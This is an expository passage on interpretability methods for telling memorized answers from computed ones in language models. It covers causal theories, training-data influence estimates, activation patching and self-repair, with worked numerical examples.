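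Halpern's 2015 definition of causation allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. The rule was active, so it must stay active when we test memory. Removing memory then leaves the answer correct, so memory alone is not a cause. Removing both routes makes the answer wrong, so the pair is the cause and each route is part of it.

Neither verdict reflects the fact that memory added more than the rule. Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, provide a way to assign shares. Start with no routes active and add them one at a time, in every possible order. A route's share is the average change in the outcome when it is added. With two routes, this gives

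memory's share = ½ × [*v*(memory) − *v*(neither)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(rule)]

where *v* is the value of the outcome with only those routes active.

If the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, memory's share is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. The rule's share is also ½. If the outcome is the margin, memory's share is ½ × (2 + 2) + ½ × (5 − 1) = 4, and the rule's is ½ × (1 + 2) + ½ × (5 − 2) = 3. These shares add up to 7, the difference in margin between having both routes and having neither. For the same network and prompt, the split between memory and the rule therefore changes from equal to 4-to-3 when the outcome is the margin instead of correctness.

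The shares for correctness also depend on the rival's logit. If it were 3.5 instead of 2 and neither route changed, memory alone would still give the right answer but the rule alone would not, so memory would get all the credit for correctness. If the rival's logit were 5, the network would need both routes to answer correctly, and the shares would be equal again. The shares of the margin would stay at 4 and 3 in every case. Correctness is the natural measure for explaining why the network chose this word over the rival, while the margin is better for showing how strongly each route supported the word.

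### When one route suppresses the other

Now suppose that the memorizing route suppresses the generalizing one, so that the rule contributes its 3 points only when memory is inactive. With both routes available, the correct answer's logit is 4 and its margin is 2. Removing memory lets the rule contribute, which gives a margin of 1. Removing only the rule leaves the margin at 2, and removing both again gives −2.

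This is a case of preemption, in which Suzy's rock now reaches the bottle first and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Likewise, memory produced the answer and the rule was only a backup. But if we record only whether the output is correct, we get the same four results as before: correct with both routes, correct with memory alone, correct with the rule alone, and wrong with neither.

The Halpern–Pearl definitions can distinguish the two cases if the description of the network includes a variable for the rule's actual contribution, which was 0 in this run. Holding that contribution at 0 while removing memory makes the answer wrong, so memory is a cause by itself. The rule is not a cause under any permitted test. The 2015 version and the earlier ones give the same result here. But if the description records only whether each route was available, the definitions give the same results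 as in the overdetermined case. Someone has to look inside the network during the original run to see whether the rule contributed.

Shapley values work less well here. For the margin, memory's share is ½ × (2 + 2) + ½ × (2 − 1) = 2.5, and the rule's is ½ × (1 + 2) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 1.5. The rule therefore gets more than a third of the credit for an answer it contributed nothing to, entirely because of what it would have done without memory. For correctness, the two shares are still equal. Shapley values average over combinations of routes, most of which did not occur, so they partly measure what each route can do, which is closer to competence than to credit.

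### Dependence does not always carry through a chain

Lewis dealt with preemption by counting C as a cause of E if a chain of dependence links them, even when E does not depend on C directly. Suppose memory first suppresses the rule and then sends a signal that raises the correct answer's logit. Blocking that signal after the suppression has taken effect would leave the correct answer's logit at 0, below the rival's 2. So the answer depends on the signal and the signal depends on memory, which links memory to the answer by a chain that the rule lacks.

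Mueller argues that chains of dependence can mislead, and uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The survival depended on the ducking, and the ducking on the boulder. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, and it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the survival. Dependence is not transitive, which means that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

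A network could contain the same pattern. For example, a stored association between Dallas and Houston might raise the score of "Houston", and a later component might detect this and lower it again. "Austin" then wins because of the correction, which happened because of the association, but "Austin" would also have won without the association. Tracing the causes backward would give the association part of the credit for the correct answer, even though it only favored a wrong one.

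According to Mueller, Halpern showed that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A if every causal path from A to C passes through B and each possible value of B can be produced by some value of A. Mueller doubts that individual neurons, attention heads or features often meet these conditions, because many components affect each one and information can usually reach the output along many paths. Every path from earlier layers to the output passes through the entire residual stream at the end of a layer, but that stream contains too much to interpret as a single step.

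Requiring every component to affect the final output directly avoids false chains, but it can hide how a mechanism works. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" when a text contains items numbered 1, 2 and 3. Earlier work had found two mechanisms behind this prediction. One promotes the next item in an ordered series, and the other copies elements of earlier lists in the same text. The first mechanism appeared to begin at a feature in layer 3.

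Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's choice of next word. This revealed a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The first search had missed these connections because it kept only components that affected the final prediction. Mueller recommends keeping some purely local connections, but not assuming that a component early in such a chain affects the output.

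### Causes that single interventions miss

Mueller also argues that searches for important components can miss redundant ones. Most searches disable one component at a time and keep those whose removal changes the result. If two components each push a third nearly to its maximum, removing either has little effect, so the search may discard both.

The two-route example shows how this can happen even when the routes simply add up. Suppose the correct answer and its rival are the only two candidates, and the outcome is the probability of the correct answer, which is 99.3 percent with both routes active. Removing memory lowers it by about 26 percentage points, and removing the rule lowers it by about 11. Removing both lowers it by 87 points, to about 12 percent, which is far more than the 37 points the separate drops add up to. With a cutoff of 15 points for counting a component as important,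 the search would keep memory and drop the rule, though the rule alone would have produced the correct answer.

The margin is a better measure here, since it falls by exactly 4 and 3. Mueller acknowledges that contributions in neural networks are often additive like this, so each one can be detected. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had already seen preemption, with backup components taking over after an ablation. Mueller argues, however, that some kinds of computation may be more redundant than others, so even a small loss could systematically hide certain mechanisms. Researchers also usually apply a cutoff to the effects, which are continuous, and so divide components into those that count and those that don't.

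For preemption, Mueller expects a simple ablation to find the active cause and miss the backup. The margin in the two-route example fits this expectation, since it falls from 2 to 1 without memory and stays at 2 without the rule. But the ablation detects memory only because the rule, its backup, is weaker. If the rule also added 4 when released, removing memory would leave the margin unchanged, and the mechanism that produced the answer would look irrelevant.

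One remedy is to disable components in combination. For two known routes this takes four runs, but 1,000 components form almost 500,000 pairs, before counting any larger groups. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a group by repeatedly adding the component with the largest effect. In the overdetermined example, this would work if the outcome were measured as the margin. It would fail if the outcome were only "correct or not", because neither route has any effect by itself, so there would be no basis for adding either one first.

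Mueller also recommends activating components where they are normally inactive. If both routes are off, switching on either one turns a wrong answer into a correct one, so the method detects both. But the rule would also pass this test in the preemption case, because the test shows only that a route can produce the answer, not whether it did so in the original run.

Mueller considers abandoning the counterfactual theory. One alternative treats causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, as when one billiard ball passes momentum to another, but it is not clear what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer. Mueller concludes that counterfactual theories are good enough if researchers interpret them correctly, especially since it is easy to change a network's activations and see what happens.

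Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a more optimistic defence. Suppose a house burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. With a time machine, one could prevent the grease fire, then go back again and prevent the lightning instead. If the house burned both times, the fire was overdetermined. Researchers can do the equivalent with a language model by running the same input repeatedly and removing a different cause each time.

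This is right about why networks are unusually good subjects for causal experiments, but two runs are not enough. Faulty wiring might also have burned the house down both times, with the grease fire and the lightning making no difference. Preventing both at once would rule this out, as the last row of the table does for the two-route network. Even then, the lightning might have struck a house that the grease fire had already destroyed, and ruling that out would require watching the original fire.

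Yetman adds that we explain a behavior when we discover that it is overdetermined. A beaver may build a dam both because it hears running water and because it tends to imitate other beavers, and someone who learns this understands the beaver better. The same could be true of a network in which memory and the rule were both active. A full account of the answer would then include both routes, and it would be a mistake to keep looking for a single one to credit.

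Yetman also points out that every science that relies on interventions has to deal with overlapping and redundant causes. Neuroscientists, for example, disrupt parts of the brain with magnetic pulses and disagree about how to interpret the results. They cannot return the same brain to exactly the same state and try another combination of disruptions, as researchers can with a network.

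## Tracing an answer to the training data

To disable a memorizing route, researchers have to know where it is in the network. If they don't, they can change the training data instead. Suppose a model's stored copy of the Dallas sentence came from a single web page. Researchers could train the model again without that page and see whether it still answers "Austin". Training-data attribution consists of experiments like this one and methods that estimate their results with less computation.

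### Retraining without an example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured how much better models predict a document when they have trained on it:

mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*

Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. The averages matter because training is partly random, so two models could differ in accuracy on a document for reasons unrelated to whether it was in their training data.

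For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 did not. The document's score is how much more accurately the first group predicted its text than the second. A news report printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Two stock-market notices written from the same template scored about 0.04, because models that had not seen one of them could still predict most of it.

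This is practical with models of 112 million parameters, but no one could train a frontier model hundreds of times to explain its answers. Even unlimited retraining would not fully settle which mechanism the original model used. If models trained without the Dallas page still answered "Austin", the original model could still have used its stored copy, with the general procedure as a backup. The retrained models are different networks, and the general procedure may have developed further in them because they had no stored copy to reduce the training error first.

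Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the original model. They split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, then compare how probable the suffix is after its own prefix and after thousands of random prefixes from the training data:

ratio = *P*(suffix | its own prefix) ÷ average *P*(suffix | random prefix)

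The ratio would be low if a model completed "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that is a common placeholder name. In a small experiment with 50 passages, the logarithm of this ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. Tiwari and colleagues then tested two families of larger models, LLaMA and OPT. An earlier criterion for memorization required only that the suffix be probable after its prefix. Between 55 and 90 percent of the passages that met it failed the new criterion.

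The ratio separates distinctive continuations from common ones, but it does not show whether the network stored an answer or computed it. The ratio for 3012 + 2473 = 5485 would be high in either case.

### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training document had counted slightly more or less in training. It uses two gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight in the network, each measuring how fast some quantity changes as that weight increases.

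Training looks for weights that make the total loss (the model's error, added up over all training documents) as small as possible. At such a minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Giving document *i* a little extra weight ε adds ε∇ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> to that gradient, where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss on the document and ∇ means "gradient of". The network's weights must then shift until the total gradient is zero again. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the total loss, which a matrix called the Hessian, *H*, describes. The shift is −ε*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>. Multiplying it by the gradient of the output and dividing by ε gives the influence:

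influence of document *i* on φ = −∇φ<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>

Here φ can be any smooth measure of the output, such as the log-probability of "Austin".

In a network with only one weight, all of these are single numbers. Suppose that increasing the weight raises the log-probability of "Austin" at a rate of 2 and lowers the loss on the document at a rate of 0.6, and that the curvature is 4. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.6) = 0.3, so counting the document 1 percent more heavily in training would raise the log-probability by about 0.003. With a curvature of 0.5, the influence would be 2.4. Flat directions therefore contribute more to the influence, and Merullo and colleagues associated these directions with memorized passages.

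Neural networks don't meet the formula's assumptions. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, and many changes to the weights have no effect on the loss, so the curvature in those directions is zero and *H* has no inverse. Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature to avoid this. For a model with billions of weights, the Hessian has billions of rows and columns, which is too large to compute. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and, in language models, usually covers only the MLPs, leaving out the attention weights, which the model also needs to answer the Dallas question.

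Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by looking at many slightly different versions of the network. Starting from the trained weights, they continue training with random noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The network wanders among nearby versions that still fit the training data well. For each version they record the loss on the document and the measure of the output, and then calculate how the two vary together:

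influence of document *i* on φ = −Cov(ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>, φ)

This works because giving a document more weight favors versions with a low loss on it. If those versions also tend to give "Austin" a high probability, the average log-probability of "Austin" rises. In the one-weight example, the nearby versions have a variance of ¼, the inverse of the curvature. The covariance is 2 × (−0.6) × ¼ = −0.3, and the influence is again 0.3. In real networks the two methods can disagree because the Bayesian method also includes effects that gradients and curvature miss.

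Both methods predict what retraining would do, so Kreer and colleagues tested them by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset. The Bayesian estimates matched the results about as well as EK-FAC's did, and both beat two other methods. When they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, and they attribute this to difficulties in sampling versions of the network. For larger language models, they compared only how much computation the methods needed, because retraining would have required too much. So the evidence that these estimates match retraining is weakest for larger models, whose answers people most want to explain.

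### Influential documents for facts and for reasoning

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to investigate whether language models retrieve answers to reasoning questions or work them out. The researchers studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers measured influence on the whole response, including the written steps.

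Scoring the full training data for one question would have taken about as much compute as training the model, so the researchers scored a sample of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens). For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. With the smaller model, they found it for 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, they found it for 30 percent of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. Each model got half of its factual questions wrong by design, so the factual percentages cover both correct and incorrect answers.

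Answers to the reasoning questions could have been missing from the top 500 because the sample didn't contain them, so Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the answer to an intermediate step but had not ranked among the most influential. However, they found a complete answer for only one of the 20, and only three intermediate steps for the slope and equation questions. The contrast with factual questions is therefore better supported for arithmetic than for the other two tasks.

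The case for procedural knowledge also rests on which documents were influential. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. Individual documents also usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, relative to how much information the response contained.

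The sample was only a small part of the training data, so the models might instead have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the influential documents they found were so relevant and the models would be unlikely to need rare documents for simple subtraction and multiplication. They present their results as evidence rather than proof, and accept that models may sometimes retrieve answers to reasoning questions.

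The results make it likely that the models learned general procedures from documents that demonstrate them, but they are weaker evidence of how a model produced any single answer. A model could have learned from many examples to work out (7 − 4) first and then multiply by 7, and still recall 3 × 7 = 21 from a memorized table.

Later work has used influence to study skills directly. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) calculated the influence of fine-tuning examples on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. Hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and code, while easy coding problems helped most with code. When they changed the training mix accordingly, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 10 to 20 percent. This suggests that influence scores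 can help researchers choose training data, but an average over 100 answers does not show which examples mattered for any one of them.

### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that the documents that most influence a model's recall of a fact often don't state that fact. They developed a gradient-based method called TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters. Unlike Ruis and colleagues, they searched the entire training set of 365 million passages. Their 5,415 test prompts asked for simple facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

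The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard text-search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and does not use the model. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the prompts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5 percent. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

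In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact had less effect on the model's prediction than the sentences TrackStar chose. So the best passages for checking an answer are often not the ones that would most strengthen the prediction.

Some of the influential passages offer clues to how the model might have reached its answer. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may guess from associations between names and nationalities. If it did so here, it was right partly by luck. For a question about another man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports "Dutch" without stating it. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a page about a comedy podcast that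 ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was formed.

TrackStar was also less likely to find passages stating a fact when that fact was extremely common in the training data. Chang and colleagues think this may be partly because the model learned such facts early, so these passages produced only small gradients by the end of training. Similarly, if a model has memorized the Dallas page so well that it predicts every word with near certainty, the page's gradient is close to zero, and its influence may look small even though the stored copy came from it. The extra training step is also limited because it measures how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how the passage changed the model during training.

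### From documents to mechanisms

The larger difficulty is that the model saw the document during training, whereas the mechanism runs when the model answers. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguishes two kinds of explanation for a model's prediction that security cameras will keep showing a diamond in a vault. One is that training made the model's predictions match reality, and real diamonds tend to stay where they are. The other describes how the weights turn the input into that prediction. ARC argues that the second should be possible without the first, because "the weights screen off the training process". Once the weights and the prompt are fixed, the model's history makes no further difference to what it computes.

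If two companies trained models on different documents and, by coincidence, ended up with identical weights, the models would carry out the same computation on the Dallas prompt, so the same mechanism would produce "Austin" in both. But the training documents behind the answer could be completely different. A list of influential documents therefore can't be a description of the mechanism.

A model's training history can be evidence about the mechanism behind an answer, because nobody fully understands the weights of a large language model. Someone who did would learn nothing more about the mechanism from the history. If the most influential documents for a slope calculation explain how to calculate slopes, that is some reason to think the model used a general procedure.

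One document can contribute to both circuits. Training on a page that says "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" could strengthen the model's knowledge of the two facts that the general procedure combines, and could also create a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The influence formula adds up effects across all the weights it covers, so a high score doesn't show which circuit produced the answer. A large effect from removing the page doesn't show that the model had stored the answer either, because the model may have needed the page to learn that Dallas is in Texas, a fact the general procedure uses.

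Researchers could calculate influence through the weights of only one circuit, using Kreer and colleagues' method, which lets them choose a subset of weights. But they would first have to find the circuit, and the two mechanisms in Liu and Lu's networks shared many neurons.

Influence contains some information about the particular run because it is calculated from the gradient of the output. In the preemption example, slightly changing the rule's weights would not affect the answer as long as the memorizing route kept suppressing the rule. Documents that shaped only the rule's weights would then have no influence, unless the inverse Hessian linked those weights to the memorizing route's weights. If both routes were active, the documents that shaped each could be influential. So influence might reveal which circuit ran if the circuits used separate weights.

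### Comparing inputs by how their losses vary

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, provide the best support for this idea. They use the same random changes to the weights as the Bayesian influence function, but compare any two inputs, whether or not the model trained on them:

*K*(*x*, *y*) = Cov(ℓ<sub>*x*</sub>, ℓ<sub>*y*</sub>)

*K* is positive when the same changes to the weights tend to raise the loss on both inputs or lower it on both, which suggests that the network processes them in similar ways. Adam and colleagues prove that *K* is zero for inputs from two tasks that use entirely separate weights. The total loss then splits into two parts, one for each set of weights, so the random changes to one set are independent of those to the other.

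To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, using a separate vocabulary for each task to encourage separate mechanisms. They calculated *K* for every pair among 10,000 inputs and plotted the inputs so that those with correlated losses were close together. The addition and division problems formed two clusters. Covariances between tasks were close to zero, much smaller than those within each task.

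A third, smaller cluster contained the problems that divide zero by another number. The answer is always zero, so a network could get them right without dividing. The method separated these from the other division problems without being given labels for them. This separation is closer to what we need to explain a single answer than the split between tasks is, because it might reflect two ways of answering within one task.

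However, Adam and colleagues did not trace the network's circuits, so they don't know whether addition and division used separate ones. The two tasks also had separate vocabularies, and therefore different input embeddings, which may account for part of the separation. They acknowledge that real networks may not keep mechanisms in separate weights, and describe the kernel as revealing "functional correlation, not causation". They see it as a source of hypotheses for experiments on circuits, and suggest that it could also help flag unusual inputs.

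The experiment also didn't include questions that the network could answer correctly in two known ways. A closer test would use a network like those in *Reason to Rote*, which had memorized some false sums and could also add. Researchers could take a correctly labeled sum from the training data and check whether its loss varies with the losses on the false sums, which the network must have memorized, or with those on unseen sums, which it must compute.

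## Changing internal activations to find what an answer depends on

Researchers can also experiment on a trained model by changing its internal activations during a single run, without changing its weights. The most common experiment of this kind is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different prompt.

### Swapping one activation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find out where the model handles the landmark, researchers choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one component, such as the MLP in one layer, with the output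 saved from the Louvre run. The later layers run as usual on the altered value. The researchers then compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris", and repeat the process for every component they want to test.

Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 6 points higher than the logit for "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt and 4 points lower on the Louvre prompt. If the swap cuts the margin from 6 to 1, it has moved it by half of the 10-point difference between the prompts. The component therefore carries much of the information about which landmark the prompt names.

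Ablation is cruder than patching because setting the component's output to zero would also remove anything it contributes about the language of the prompt, or about the fact that the question concerns a place. The model might fail for any of those reasons. Both methods can push the network away from the states that real prompts produce, but ablation tends to push it further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a value saved from one prompt may be incompatible with the rest of the run it is patched into, and recommends control experiments in which researchers patch unrelated activations.

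### Restoring an activation or damaging it

Researchers can swap activations in either direction. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, they copy an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt, where the model no longer gives the original answer. This tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the answer back. In noising, they copy an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, which tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary for the answer.

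Damaging components and restoring them can give conflicting results about which ones matter. If a circuit needs both A and B, damaging either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one after both are damaged doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging only one leaves the answer correct.

The two-route network from the earlier discussion of causation shows what each test can find. Its memorizing route adds 4 points to the correct answer and its rule route adds 3, while the rival answer has 2. Suppose neither route adds anything to the correct answer on the altered prompt, so the margin there is −2. The table gives the margin after each patch, first when both routes are active and then when the memorizing route suppresses the rule route.

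| Patch | Both routes active | Memory suppresses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Damage memory's output | 1 | 1 |
| Damage the rule's output | 2 | 2 |
| Restore memory's output | 2 | 2 |
| Restore the rule's output | 1 | −2 |

Only restoring the rule's output distinguishes the two networks. The saved output is what the rule contributed in the original run, which was 3 points if the rule was active and 0 if memory was suppressing it. This works only if researchers save the activation after the suppression takes effect. If they restored an earlier part of the rule's circuit, memory would not suppress it in the altered run, and the rule would bring the answer back in both networks.

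Restoring a component also restores the effects of everything that fed into it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, even though that output originally depended on the head. Likewise, restoring the whole residual stream at the final token after the last layer always brings the answer back, whichever mechanism produced it. To tell two mechanisms apart, researchers have to restore activations from before the point where their effects merge.

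*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common practice of calling a set of components *the* mechanism after showing that patching them changes a model's behavior on average. Other components might have served equally well, and an average over many prompts doesn't show that the patched components were necessary for any particular prompt.

### What the altered prompt decides

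A patch reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation would locate where the model represents the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate where the model selects which fact about the landmark to recall. If one prompt is about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about which country Joe Biden leads, the patch will miss any component that makes country names in general more likely, even if the answer depends on it. That component does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

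The choice of prompts matters a great deal when testing whether a model recalled an answer or computed it. Changing 36 + 59 to 36 + 58 changes both which stored answer would apply and the result of adding. Patching activations between these prompts could therefore show where the model handles the second number without showing whether it recalled or computed the answer.

An altered prompt that disturbs one mechanism more than the other would be more useful. For example, the researchers could change 36 + 59 to 59 + 36. The correct answer is still 95, so they would look for a smaller margin instead of a different answer. If the model had stored the sum in only one order, replacing the memorizing circuit's activations with those from the reversed sum should lower the margin. But they would first need evidence that the model had stored only one order.

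### Following single paths and estimating effects

Patching a component causes a change that spreads to everything later in the network. Path patching limits the change to the connection between two chosen components. Suppose component A affects the output and component B reads from A. A might act through B, or it might act directly while B only strengthens or weakens its effect. Patching each component in the ordinary way can give the same results in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output changes the output only if A acts directly.

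Testing every component this way takes many runs, so for large models Heimersheim and Nanda suggest faster approximations such as attribution patching. This method uses the gradient of the margin, taken with respect to the activations instead of the weights:

estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) × gradient of the margin

If an activation would change from 1 to 3 and the gradient is −0.5, the estimated effect is −1. One gradient calculation covers every component. The estimate assumes that the margin changes at the same rate throughout the swap, which is often wrong for large changes. In Mueller's example, where two components each push a third nearly to its maximum, the gradients for both would be close to zero, so the estimate can miss redundant causes too.

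### Self-repair

Even an exact measurement can understate what a component did, because later components may compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured a direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and a total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

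In most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct contribution to the answer's logit. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removal also deprives later layers of anything they needed from that layer. Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that added 2 points would lower the answer's logit by only 0.6.

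The compensation was also quite regular. The direct effect of layer 23 (of 32) explained 92 percent of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. The model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected was the cause.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer responsible for an answer is the one that had the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensated after the ablation. They suggest using Halpern's work on causation to decide. A later layer that contributed nothing until the ablation was only a backup, as in the preemption case.

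Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head that had favored the correct token improved the model's prediction.

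Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before the unembedding, a step called LayerNorm divides the final vector by a number proportional to its size. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, removing it makes the vector smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30 percent of self-repair. With *S* and *S*′ as the divisors before and after the ablation, the effect is

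change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

If a correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling hides more than half of the head's effect, although no other component's output changed. The same rescaling would add only 0.04 to a logit margin of 2, which is a good reason to measure the margin.

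A small ablation effect doesn't show that a component was unused, because later components can compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about this self-repair, since it is usually incomplete and the remaining 30 percent of a large effect is still visible. Their view is reasonable for averages over many prompts but less reassuring for a single answer, because repair on one prompt can be nearly complete. Researchers can measure a component's direct effect in the original run without ablation, but a late MLP layer may have cancelled part of even a large direct effect before it reached the output.

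### Patching part of an activation

A layer's activation usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it, hoping to isolate a single concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected change in output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the concept.

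For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, *x* and *y*. *x* is 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the altered one, but no later component uses it. *y* is 0 on both prompts, but increasing it would raise the score of the original answer. The altered run therefore has the activation (−1, 0). Researchers then patch this activation along the diagonal, the direction in which *x* and *y* increase together. To match the original run's position along that diagonal, they add 1 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1).

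Now *y* is 1, and the original answer returns. The researchers have combined a difference that affects nothing with a pathway that was dormant on both prompts, which makes it look as if they have found where the model tells the prompts apart. Patching the whole activation would have given (1, 0), with no effect on the answer. This is a serious risk when a network may contain several mechanisms, because a patch that activates a dormant one could make it look like the source of the answer.

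*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this analysis. Almost any direction, including one that a model really does use, can be split into a part that later components read and a part that they ignore, so finding an ignored part is not enough to dismiss a result. A better check is whether the part that later components read differs between the two prompts before any intervention. In the two-number example it doesn't, because *y* is 0 on both.

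### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored where she was born, or because her name looks Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes correctly. Earlier researchers had used these prompts to study how models recall facts. The model had probably relied on simple cues, such as the form of a name, for 510 of the prompts, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorized the facts.

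Saynova and colleagues developed a procedure called PrISM for collecting purer examples. It applies three criteria:

- *Is the model completing a fact?* The prompt must name a subject and a relation, such as a person and "was born in", and the prediction must be the right type of thing, such as a place.
- *Is the prediction confident?* It must be among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. A prediction that appears for only one rewording counts as a guess.
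- *Does the prediction avoid heuristics?* The researchers looked for words shared by the subject and the answer, for names that suggest the answer, and for wordings that favor a particular answer whoever the subject is. They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model had memorized the fact.

The heuristics group covered invented people, about whom the model could not have memorized anything. The exact-recall group included only predictions that were confident, correct and probably memorized, with no sign of a heuristic.

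The researchers then applied causal tracing, a form of patching, to 1,000 examples from each group in GPT-2 XL. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which normally makes the original prediction much less probable. They restored one saved activation at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

| Group | Activations that mattered most |
|---|---|
| Generic language modeling (ordinary text, no fact requested) | Late layers at the prompt's last token |
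| Guesswork | Late layers at the prompt's last token |
| Heuristics | No position stood out |
| Exact recall | MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token |

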